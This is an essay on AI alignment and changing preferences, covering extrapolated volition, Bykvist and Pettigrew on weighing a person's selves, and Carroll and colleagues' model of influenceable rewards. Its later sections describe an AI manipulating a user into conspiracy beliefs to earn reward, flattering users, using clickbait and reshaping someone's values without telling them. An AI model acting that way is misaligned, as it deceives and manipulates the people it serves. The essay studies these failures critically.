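Another commenter argues that an advisor who enjoyed such a wonderful existence should recommend raising Fred to the same level. The commenter adds that the AI must know how to do this because it created the advisor. But the AI might be able to simulate an improved Fred without knowing how to turn the living Fred into one, and he might not want the change.

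Yudkowsky's answer works if contrast is the only reason for the advisor's verdict. It doesn't help if the advisor now cares most about something Fred's life will never contain, such as an art form Fred can't perceive. The advisor could then judge Fred's life worthless without any bias from loss, and Fred would be entitled to ask, as Rosati and Johnston do, why he should adopt that standard.

### Trusting warnings more than instructions

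In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard against advice that the present person can't understand. He thought distance and spread should weaken an instruction to do something much more quickly than a warning not to do it. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't comprehend. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

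The rule comes from his plan for humanity as a whole. He thinks it takes less influence to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer everyone into one. If the range ruled out were narrower, he would accept a warning from a more distant self, with less agreement behind it.

Applied to one person, the rule also gives some protection against the advisor who wants Fred dead. The advice doesn't count as a mere warning against staying alive, because it would rule out every future in which Fred survives, not just a narrow range. The AI should therefore demand much better evidence for it than for a warning about a particular glass of petrol. Yudkowsky adds that when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

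The rule still lets a distant self overrule Fred in some cases. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should normally give way if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he takes a stricter view of genies. If a genie explained why Fred's wish was dangerous, and then granted it because Fred angrily ordered it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred.

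That is persuasive when the wish would kill Fred, who presumably doesn't want to die. It is less persuasive as a general case for vetoes, because enough vetoes can amount to an instruction. An AI that warned Fred away from every city but one, and enforced its warnings, would have decided where he lived. To avoid this, it would have to consider the combined effect of its warnings as well as judge each one. The rule limits the damage a mistaken extrapolation can do, but it doesn't show that the distant self represents Fred, so even a harmless warning might not come from him in any meaningful sense.

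### Small gains in intelligence

An extrapolation might also stop representing Fred so gradually that no single step looked like a mistake. *Troubles with CEV Part1* applies Parfit's account of change over time to changes in intelligence, and calls the result the small accretions objection. If each small gain in intelligence removes a little of what matters in a person's survival, a slightly smarter version of someone might represent them well, and a still smarter version might represent that one well, while the last in the series hardly represented the original person. The post asks whether a person would let her extrapolation vote for her, and suggests that "maybe smarter versions of ourselves are not us at all".

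The earlier calculation, in which Fred kept 95% of his remaining connections at each step, shows how such losses could add up. But it assumed that every step causes a loss, and getting smarter might not. A commenter under the post argues that gains in knowledge and rationality needn't count as losses of connectedness, because anyone who tries to reason out what they really want is already committed to being rational and has little reason to object if the process makes them more so.

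*The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), from a dissertation by the philosopher Max More, gives this reply a firmer basis. He measures connectedness by the share of the earlier person that survives in the later one, not the share of the later person that comes from the earlier one. If Fred has 1,000 psychological features, keeps them all and gains 9,000 more, his old features make up only a tenth of him, but his connectedness to his earlier self is still 100%.

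More also thinks that connections of values and long-term projects should count for much more than those of ordinary beliefs and memories. In one of his examples, a computer analyst leaves the CIA to lobby for changes in schools. His days look completely different, but he still has the same deep fear that American society is becoming corrupt, and has found what he thinks is a better way to act on it. If Fred's extrapolation mainly changes his beliefs about how to get what he wants, it may lose much less of him than a simple count of connections would suggest.

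Even changes a person hopes for can lower connectedness. More imagines two futures in which he has kept 40% of his present attributes, after weighting. In one he has shed traits he dislikes and gained abilities he wanted, and in the other he has declined. He argues that people can reasonably care more about a later self who is closer to their ideal than the percentage alone would justify. He says that tying concern strictly to connectedness would encourage stagnation.

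These replies show that an extrapolation can preserve what matters, but not that any particular one will. A feature can survive but lose influence. If Fred keeps his love for his family but acquires nine stronger interests, he has lost nothing by More's measure, yet his family now ranks tenth among his interests. Caring about a later self also doesn't require letting that self decide. Parents care deeply about their children's futures without thinking that a child's adult self should be able to overrule them now.

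The small accretions objection is therefore still a reason to check the whole path. An AI comparing the last Fred with the first would need to look at how his values rank against each other, as well as whether they are still there.

### Judging the future by present values

Yudkowsky's comment under crazy88's essay suggests a different role for the first Fred. Yudkowsky knows that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was an absolutely great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. He therefore proposes that an AI should judge the experiences a person might have by that person's present values, including their present values about whether new desires should be satisfied. The AI should not adopt a future self's cravings at full strength, which he calls having "direct empathy" with that self.

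This is a better answer to Rosati than insisting that the advisor is really Fred. The advisor's knowledge still counts, because Fred needs to know what heroin would do to him. But the advice comes from evaluating that knowledge by Fred's own values, so he would find it harder to say "So what?" Yudkowsky's proposal also resembles Noggle's rule that corrections should leave a person's central concerns in place, although it isn't limited to central concerns.

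Yudkowsky acknowledges that this mostly moves Sobel's problem. The AI now needs a way to represent how Fred cares about his future selves without simply adopting what they want. Heroin and opera could both give Fred a desire he doesn't have today. He might welcome a love of opera that came from learning to listen, and reject a craving that came from a drug. Many people would share these views, but an AI would have to find out whether Fred does, and he may never have thought about it.

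A person's present values can also be at fault. Shemmer's prejudiced man would use his present values to reject the life that would make him happier, just as Fred uses his to reject heroin. The AI could look for another of the man's values that counted against the prejudice, such as a wish to be fair. If he had no such value, judging his future by his present values would leave his prejudice in place.

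crazy88 and the co-author's point about tolerating errors doesn't help with this. It can excuse an AI that is sometimes wrong about what a person's present values recommend, or about what their future values would be. It can't say which of the two the AI should be estimating. Rosati's objection to the advisor's authority therefore survives whenever the idealization changes what the person cares about most. An AI could tell the prejudiced man that he would be happier without his hatred, and show him the evidence. If he understood the evidence and still refused, the AI might have good moral reasons to disagree with him, but it couldn't claim to be speaking for him.

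## Whose preferences count when a person changes

Yudkowsky's proposal to judge a person's futures by their present values gives a sensible answer about heroin, but it is harder to defend when the person's present values and the ones they would acquire are both reasonable. Suppose Fred can either teach philosophy in Oxford or play folk fiddle in Sweden, and whichever life he chooses, he will come to prefer it to the other. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, pairs this example with a less happy one, in which someone who marries will adopt perfectionist standards and wish they were single, while someone who stays single will wish they were married. The selves who disagree are people Fred could really become, not idealized advisors, so an AI acting for him would face the problem even if it considered only his ordinary life.

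### Bykvist's inconsistency

Bykvist uses a grid to show how a person living each of their possible lives would rate all of those lives. A positive number means they favor a life, a negative number means they disfavor it, and zero means they are indifferent.

| | Rating of life 1 | Rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If the person leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If the person leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Life 2 might make Fred more cheerful about everything. He would like life 2, and he would also think fondly of life 1, which he would have found dull if he had led it.

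Two principles about such cases both seem right. Bykvist calls the first World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for someone if and only if they would favor it while leading it. He calls the other Dominance: if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, the preferred life is better for them. Applied to the grid, they lead to a contradiction:

1. Life 1 is not good for Fred, because he would rate it at 0 while leading it.
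2. Life 2 is good for him, because he would rate it at 6 while leading it.
3. A life that is not good for him can't be better for him than one that is, so life 1 is not better than life 2.
4. But Fred would prefer life 1 in either life, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. By Dominance, life 1 is better than life 2.

More information would resolve some conflicts between possible selves. A bachelor who learns that he would dislike being married may stop wanting to marry, if he wanted it only on the condition that he would still want it afterward. But ideals aren't conditional in this way. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred thinks its value doesn't depend on whether they will like it. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest and healthy even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. Two selves with different ideals could therefore agree on every fact, including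 how each of them would feel, and still disagree about which life is better.

A theorist could get agreement by defining ideal preferences as the ones that match what is objectively desirable. But then what is good for Fred would depend only on the objective facts, not on his preferences.

Relying on the preferences Fred actually ends up with doesn't help either. By that rule, the academic life is best if he goes to Oxford and the fiddler's life is best if he goes to Sweden, so he would need to know what he was going to do before he could work out what he should do. An AI that followed this rule could justify steering him to either place.

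Bykvist resolves the conflict by keeping World-Bound Well-Being and rejecting Dominance. On his view, each possible self's preferences count only in evaluating the life that self would lead. Life 2 is therefore better, because Fred would give it a 6 while leading it, but would give life 1 a 0 while leading that one. These two numbers lie on the grid's diagonal.

He supports this with a case in which someone would rate both lives at −20 if they led the first, and both at 20 if they led the second. They would be indifferent between the lives either way, but they would detest the first while living it and love the second, so it would be absurd to call the lives equally good. Dominance can also produce a cycle when there are three lives, ranking life 1 above life 2, life 2 above life 3, and life 3 above life 1, even though the person's preferences within each life are consistent.

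This is a convincing reason to reject Dominance, but the diagonal rule works only if the ratings deserve to count. Bykvist assumes that they are already rational, autonomous and authentic. An AI could raise Fred's rating of his life by making him easy to please, and without that assumption the rule would count this as an improvement. The rule also gives no weight to Fred's view at the time he chooses, even if he loathes the man he would become.

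### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the present self a say along with the past and future ones. He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, which parenthood would reduce, but he had seen other people's priorities change when they became parents and thought his might too. His solution is to treat a person as a group made up of their selves at different times, which he has also called a "corporate entity".

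Each self gives each outcome a utility, a number that measures how strongly that self values it. The value of an option is then a weighted average:

value = (past weight × past utility) + (present weight × present utility) + (future weight × future utility)

The weights add up to 1. The future utility comes from the self who would exist if Fred took that option, the only self who would count under Bykvist's rule.

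Suppose, with invented numbers, that option A is to remain childless and option B is to adopt:

| | Past Fred | Present Fred | Future Fred | Value with equal weights | Value with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4.33 | 5.8 |
| Option B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.67 | 4.8 |

Fred should adopt if his past, present and future selves get equal weight, but he should remain childless if his present self gets 60% of the weight. Past Fred rates the options equally, so only the other two weights matter. Remaining childless scores 3 points higher than adopting for present Fred and 4 points lower for future Fred, so it wins whenever present Fred's weight is more than four-thirds of future Fred's.

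When the outcome is uncertain, Pettigrew multiplies each outcome's average by the probability the person now gives to that outcome. He shows that the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In his example, he might adopt a girl called Sophie, who could turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. His own tastes will change as he learns more about her. If he lists the outcomes as adopting and not adopting, adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If he also lists Sophie's possible personalities and the ways his tastes might develop, adopting is worth 0.

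Pettigrew's remedy is to include in the description of each option every detail that any of Fred's selves will ever care about. This would be hard for an AI, which would have to know what future Fred might care about before it could describe his options properly.

### Why the selves need a common scale

The averages make sense only if an 8 from present Fred means the same as an 8 from future Fred, but the usual way of measuring utility doesn't guarantee this. We choose two arbitrary numbers for a person's worst and best outcomes. For anything in between, we look for a gamble between those two outcomes that the person thinks is exactly as good. If Fred is indifferent between a quiet weekend and a gamble with a 70% chance of his best outcome and a 30% chance of his worst, the weekend's utility is 70% of the way up the scale. Pettigrew compares averaging such utilities across selves to working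 out the Earth's mean temperature with Celsius readings from one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings from the other.

Suppose we halve future Fred's utilities, from 3 and 7 to 1.5 and 3.5. The new numbers represent his preferences equally well. But with equal weights, option A is now worth 3.83 and option B is worth 3.5, so the recommendation reverses and Fred should remain childless, even though nothing about him has changed.

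Harsanyi offers one possible solution. He thought we could imagine being different people in different situations and rank those combinations. Fred could do the same with his own selves. But Pettigrew points out that this is hardest when we most need it. A childless man may be unable to judge whether losing his job now would be worse than being a father whose child had lost a job. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls experiences like parenthood transformative, argues that people can't make such judgments in advance.

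Another solution is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale, which raises his utility for a lemon ice cream. But imagining a worse torture doesn't make him value ice cream more. Pettigrew concludes that the standard methods fail, although he thinks a closely related one can succeed.

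An AI might look for evidence of a desire's strength in its usual effects. Pettigrew notes that the more we want something, the more losing it disappoints us and the more we will risk to get it. Harsanyi thought that someone who had risked his life to escape a government that barred him from university must have valued education very highly. But these effects can also change for other reasons. If Fred becomes calmer with age, he may show less disappointment without caring any less.

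Bykvist's rule needs a common scale less often. Bykvist can compare a life Fred would like with one Fred would dislike without knowing how strong either attitude is. If Fred would like being a fiddler and would also like being a philosopher, Bykvist has to compare the strengths of the two attitudes. He defends this by saying that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

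### How much weight each self should get

Pettigrew defends giving some weight to past selves, though this may seem odd. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and gave up time with her friends to practice and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier studying has helped her get a university place. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably take her earlier wishes into account, as a woman might consider what her late grandmother wanted if the grandmother had made sacrifices for her. He argues that someone who has benefited in this way can even be obliged to give past selves some weight.

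Pettigrew builds on Parfit's idea that we may care less about a later self we are less connected to. He counts shared values among the connections, and draws on Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate. The young man signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Since a person can normally release us from a promise we made to them, he infers that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person she made the promise to.

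If shared values count, future Fred's weight should fall as his values move away from present Fred's. Pettigrew uses this to deal with future selves who have extreme preferences. Fernando wants to commit 10% of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. If his future self's weight depended only on how far away retirement was, a future Fernando who felt strongly enough would always get his way. Pettigrew replies that as those feelings grow stronger, they move further from Fernando's present values and so get less weight.

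This reply works only if the weight falls fast enough. If the future self's utility doubles and his weight falls by a quarter, his influence still grows by half. Weighting by shared values also risks the stagnation that Max More warned about, because future Fred's preferences would count for less if he outgrew a prejudice.

In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is deciding between two careers. She now rates life as a police officer at 2 and life as a conservation officer at 6. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity and would rate that life at 18. She should therefore join if her future self's ratings get more than a quarter of the total weight. Aneri would be adapting to a job she had chosen, but an AI with influence over her could deliberately create an enthusiastic future self and then cite that enthusiasm to justify what it had done.

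### When the AI can change the person

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives numerical rewards and learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. The standard mathematical model has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action will lead to, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so two selves can score the same step differently. The AI's actions affect which self comes next:

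T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that a situation *s* and a self θ will become *s′* and θ′ after the AI takes action *a*.

A designer using this model has to decide which self scores each step. If one policy is best by every possible self's standards, the decision makes no difference. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, and he gives the AI −100 for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives the AI 100 each time it shows him another. If Bob's preferences at each step determine that step's score, the AI has a net score of 100 by the third step, and the best policy is to keep him a conspiracy theorist. This scoring is a moment-by-moment version of Bykvist's diagonal rule,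 but without Bykvist's assumption that the ratings are autonomous.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the score. They illustrate the problems with several of them by adapting another example from Parfit. A man called Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. An AI could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet if he became one.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
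|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The last self, for every step | The AI has even more freedom to manipulate Bob, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | The AI keeps Derek writing poetry that he has come to hate, or stops someone from outgrowing a bad view |
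| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | The AI can still push Derek into poetry, and can't count improvements that only it could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the AI must leave the natural course of the person's preferences unchanged | The AI may not cause even helpful changes |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | The AI can still use clickbait, and is less capable |
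| Privileged reward | One self whom the designer considers correct | The designer must say which self that is, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximize real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished responses, which is closer to final reward. This could help explain why chatbots flatter their users, because people score a response after it has had a chance to win them over.

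Stopping an AI from planning far ahead might make it safer in some cases but not in others. Bob's AI would no longer have a reason to accept an early penalty for the sake of later rewards. But a short-sighted system would use clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the user loses trust only later. A system that planned further ahead might avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's CEV as a form of privileged reward. Even if its designers chose the right idealized Fred, an AI that maximized that self's score might change the living Fred in ways that made him less like that self, just as satisfying Derek's ambition turns him into someone who no longer has it. Carroll and colleagues also limit their model to selves the person could become, which might exclude the idealized Fred.

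Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible self expects it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This would allow an AI to teach Fred a language if all his possible selves would be glad of it. But in Bob's case it allows only inaction, because any other policy would be worse for at least one of the two Bobs. It also gives a veto to selves who perhaps shouldn't have one, so a Bob whom someone else had manipulated could block the AI from helping him recover.

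The examples are small and artificial, so they can't show how often real systems would go wrong, but they do show that each objective can fail even when the AI knows every possible self's preferences exactly. Carroll and colleagues also raise a harder problem, which is that a change we would welcome can produce the same scores. Suppose the AI plays Bob opera, which he hates at first and later loves. If the scores are identical, no formula that uses only the scores can permit the opera and forbid the conspiracy theories, so the designer has to judge whether the change is legitimate.

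### Telling legitimate change from manipulation

Asking the person afterward is not a good enough test. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to choose well. On their test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterward, with good information and clear thinking. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection from Paul and Sunstein himself. Suppose a government nudges a happily childless man into adopting. He comes to love his child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but he approves only because the nudge changed his values.

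We could also require approval beforehand, which would rule out this nudge, but Pettigrew thinks even that isn't enough. An example from his book suggests why. He is choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and has no preference between them. Whichever he reads, he will be glad he chose it over the other. But the bleak one will lower his spirits so much that he will give a low rating even to the book he is glad he read. He wouldn't object beforehand to a nudge toward the bleak novel, and he would be glad of it afterward, but the cheerful one would have been better for him.

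How long a change lasts also matters. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that once they log on they will want to stay for thirty, and afterward will again wish they had stayed for five. Most of us side with the preference the person has before and after the temptation, and an app that logs them off seems helpful. The same reasoning doesn't favor the preferences a new parent had before having a child, because the parent's preferences don't change back.

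An AI may not know whether a person has changed their mind or is giving in to temptation. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided that she would rather enjoy her meals. If the AI always enforces her first instruction, it subjects her to what Pettigrew, discussing a similar rule, calls "the dead hand of the past". Delaying the order would help the AI tell the two apart, since cravings usually pass.

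*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sorts preference changes by their causes. Some changes come from learning facts or thinking harder, and extrapolation can account for these. But values also drift, and people sometimes change them on purpose, for example by practicing an art until they can appreciate it. People also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In these cases the new preferences may be no more informed or rational than the old ones, so extrapolating from better information doesn't determine which to follow.

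Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also wary of averaging the preferences of a person's selves at different times, because this ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person rather than a collection of moments. They would train an AI to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximizing anyone's preferences. A good assistant admits when two options are hard to compare, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets the person's values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, but does not manipulate the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to help set the standards.

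This suits Fred's choice between Oxford and Sweden better than any of the formulas, because an assistant can explain both lives to him without deciding which future Fred matters more. But it is less helpful when the AI has to act, or when its explanation will affect what Fred wants. It also relies on "normatively acceptable" change, which is what we were trying to define.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, say more about what would make a change acceptable. They argue that influence is unavoidable, because people form many of their preferences through using technology and dealing with others. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to people's news feeds altered the emotions they expressed. That shows influence on a large scale, although expressing a different emotion is a much smaller change than acquiring a different value. Kanwal and Tran would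 let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the AI should not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject what happened when they look back on it at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** the AI should not change their preferences too much or too quickly.
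- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

For bounded influence, they compare the preferences Fred would be expected to have with the AI to those he would have under some baseline, such as doing without the AI or learning from a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the constraint has two parts:

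Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B limits the total influence over the period, and δ limits the difference at any one time.

These constraints handle Bob's case better than reward alone does. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect him, because he would endorse the conspiracy theories at the end. Epistemic integrity would, because the theories are false. The constraints are less effective when no facts are at stake. An AI could gradually turn Fred from a man who cares about his friends into one who cares about his career, without telling him anything false. If the later Fred was content and untroubled by conflict, only the limits on influence would prevent this. A designer who reset B every year would allow the kind of slow replacement that many small steps of extrapolation can produce.

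Kanwal and Tran leave open the values of B and δ, the choice of baseline, and how to measure distance between preferences. The baseline is especially difficult because people's moral judgments can shift without an AI, which may make the AI's influence hard to tell from ordinary drift. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is the wrong standard when someone is already heading toward addiction or violence, since that person might need a large change.

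It would help to know whether the person asked for the change. In his 2018 book, Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail would gradually have that effect. If he asked an AI to help, it could suggest evenings with Gail, and few people would call this manipulation. It would look very different if the AI decided by itself that Giang was too serious and filled his calendar with these evenings without telling him. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly express Giang's wish, because its reward functions don't score the change from one self to another. They suggest adding such a score.

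Pettigrew (2021) explains why such wishes wouldn't settle every case. People's preferences about what to value often change along with their values. After a year with Gail, Giang might want to become more frivolous than he would have agreed to at the start. If the AI followed each new request, it could lead him far from what he first wanted, but if it held him to the original limit forever, he could never change his mind about how serious to be. The AI could instead pause at the limit, remind him of his original request, and give him some time without its suggestions before he decided whether to go further.

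## Whether extrapolating one person gives one answer

Giang might make one decision if he spent his pause rereading his old diaries, and another if he spent it talking to his colleagues. If years of reflection work the same way, there may be several correct answers to what a person would want after thinking longer. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible Freds, all starting as the same hunter-gatherer, would probably write different AIs.

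### Two Freds who have read the same books

Chance events could make the Freds diverge, and so could the order in which they hear the same arguments. People judge a new argument by the standards they hold when they hear it. If it changes those standards, they will judge the next argument differently.

Suppose we measure how much Fred cares about ambition on a scale from 0 to 100, and he starts at 50. A book by a Stoic argues for 25, and a book about success argues for 75. Fred adopts a book's conclusion if it is within 30 points of his own view, and otherwise dismisses it. If he reads the Stoic first, he moves to 25 and then dismisses the book about success, which is now 50 points away. If he reads the books in the other order, he ends at 75. Rereading them makes no difference. Both versions of Fred have read both books, and they could agree about every fact.

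Adding a moderate book that argues for 50 would bring either Fred back to the middle. But the next book he reread would move him to one side again, so the result would depend on when the AI stopped.

Real people are less mechanical, but how they change also depends on what happened earlier. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. The person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. Carlsmith suspects that accidents like this could still affect the values of a being who eventually learned everything.

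An AI could tell each Fred about the other. If they disagreed about a fact, learning this would give both a reason for doubt, since the order in which someone reads two books doesn't affect which one is true. It is less clear that they should doubt their values. If the right level of ambition for Fred is simply whatever he would conclude it is, neither Fred has missed anything. Each might think of his reading the way people think of their home towns. They would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, but that doesn't give them a reason to love their own less.

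Fred's wish to be a better person could make the disagreement smaller or larger. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may carry that uncertainty into many other decisions.

### Sobel's "too many voices"

In 1994, Sobel raised a related problem for ideal advisor theories. A person's outlook changes over time, so a fully informed Fred at twenty may disagree with a fully informed Fred at sixty. Anyone who defines Fred's good as what his informed self would want must then specify which informed self they mean.

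Choosing the informed self from one particular day seems arbitrary. Combining the informed selves from every day requires a way to weigh their wishes against each other, which was already difficult for Fred's actual past and future selves. The case of the two books suggests that the informed selves might not all agree, so we would need an argument to assume that they do.

If order matters, Fred may have many informed selves even for a single day. He could read ten books in 3,628,800 different orders. Most of these orders might lead to the same preferences, but an AI could not assume so.

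### Who chooses the procedure

On one view, something is valuable relative to a person because of the attitudes they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Carlsmith says this has been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he doubts it can supply a single authoritative standard.

He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a special slot. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the slot still contained the same instruction. People have no such slot, and their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together. The ideal process is supposed to turn these into a consistent set of values. On this view, the process determines what the person's values are, so we can't choose a process by checking whether it leaves those values unchanged.

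Joe Carlsmith imagines giving himself full information, which might require a brain the size of a galaxy. The resulting "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He says the patterns probably aren't conscious, and he can't explain their appeal to the present Joe. The present Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't think it matters much whether galaxy Joe is numerically the same person, since some form of psychological continuity might be enough. The present Joe needs to know whether the process showed galaxy Joe something valuable or just turned him into an alien.

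The same doubt can arise about an ordinary book. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns altruists into egoists. Anyone who has read it will say it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing. An AI extrapolating the altruist's preferences has to decide whether to simulate the altruist reading the novel.

One of the three ways Carlsmith considers for choosing a procedure is to look for one that is best whatever the person thinks of it, such as giving them full information. But full information doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple moral principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. If Fred can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts known now, learning more facts may not help him.

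We might instead let the actual Fred choose the procedure. He may be as torn about procedures as he is about everything else, and trivial circumstances might change his choice. He could also choose badly, for example by picking a procedure that locks in his beliefs before he has learned much. And it isn't obvious why his wishes about procedures should overrule all his other wishes.

Letting an idealized Fred choose the procedure is circular, because we would first have to decide how to idealize him. Requiring that each procedure produce someone who approves of it is too weak a test. A Fred brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it had led him to pursue paperclips. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help, because if ten copies of Fred should think for a thousand years, it is hard to say why a hundred copies shouldn't think for a billion.

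Yudkowsky avoids the circle by refining Fred's idea of wisdom in stages until it stops changing. He admits that different starting points might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard, but this doesn't trouble him as long as the resulting world is a nice place to live. That is reasonable when every endpoint is acceptable. But if one endpoint makes Fred a monk and another makes him a banker, the AI still has to choose between them, and Fred may care a great deal which it chooses.

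Carlsmith allows that many idealization procedures might converge. Even if they don't, he thinks their results may have a lot in common. For example, he doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could.

Someone might argue that Fred should therefore bet on convergence. If the procedures converge, he gains by following them, and if they don't, he loses nothing because no result is better than another. A commenter replies to Carlsmith that this is a good bet only for people whose values are still unsettled. If Fred is sure that he wants to stay loyal to his friends, he could lose that conviction by following a more or less arbitrarily chosen procedure.

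Carlsmith concludes that a hypothetical self has authority over a person only if the person gives it authority. A friend of his was distressed that the friend's idealized self might be like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealization procedure led to it. This makes idealization less threatening but also less useful, because part of its appeal was that it explained how people could be wrong about what they value. It can't explain that if people are free to reject any result they dislike.

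### A parliament of Freds

The parliament that crazy88 and the co-author propose is also meant to combine Fred's many voices. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested a parliament for people unsure which moral theory is right. For one person, it would work like this:

1. The AI simulates versions of Fred that start from different times in his life.
2. It extrapolates each of them along different paths, such as different courses of study or different careers.
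3. It gives some of these versions seats in a parliament.
4. The members vote on choices and trade with one another.
5. The AI treats the outcome as an estimate of what Fred values.

They think they would know more about their own values if they learned how such a parliament had voted. That seems plausible, but the vote can depend heavily on how the AI allocates the seats. Suppose it simulates Fred from the ages of 20, 40 and 60, and has him either study or travel before he decides where to live:

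| Starting age | Studies first | Travels first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Oxford | Sweden |
| 40 | Oxford | Sweden |
| 60 | Oxford | Oxford |

With one seat for each version, Oxford wins by four votes to two. If the designer divides travel into four paths (by train, ship or bicycle, or on foot), there are 15 seats and Sweden wins by eight votes to seven, even though the mode of transport makes no difference to what any Fred concludes.

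The AI could instead weight each path by how likely Fred is to follow it in real life. But if Fred were poor, few members of his parliament would have been able to travel or study, so his poverty would help determine what counted as his considered opinion. The designer could avoid this by giving more seats to paths with better reflection, but would first need to know what good reflection is.

The voting rule matters too. Suppose three members are choosing between teaching, playing the fiddle and farming. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the fiddle, then farming, then teaching, and the third prefers farming, then teaching, then the fiddle. Teaching beats the fiddle, the fiddle beats farming, and farming beats teaching, each by two votes to one. If the parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, whoever sets the order of votes decides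 Fred's career.

Trading solves part of this problem. A member who cares most about Fred's job could support free evenings for music in return for a fiddler's vote on the job. Each member compares only their own wishes, so they need no common scale. But trading doesn't show whether the fiddler cares more about music than the other member cares about teaching. With equal votes, a member who cares mildly about everything has as much power as one who cares passionately.

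A commenter under the essay asks why a parliament should solve this problem within one person when it hasn't solved it between people. One possible answer is that Fred's versions share memories up to the point where they separate, so they could all measure other harms against the toothache he had at nineteen. This should work fairly well for versions that separated last year. It works less well for the versions whose votes are hardest to compare, such as a monk and a gambler who separated forty years ago and now disagree about how much pain matters.

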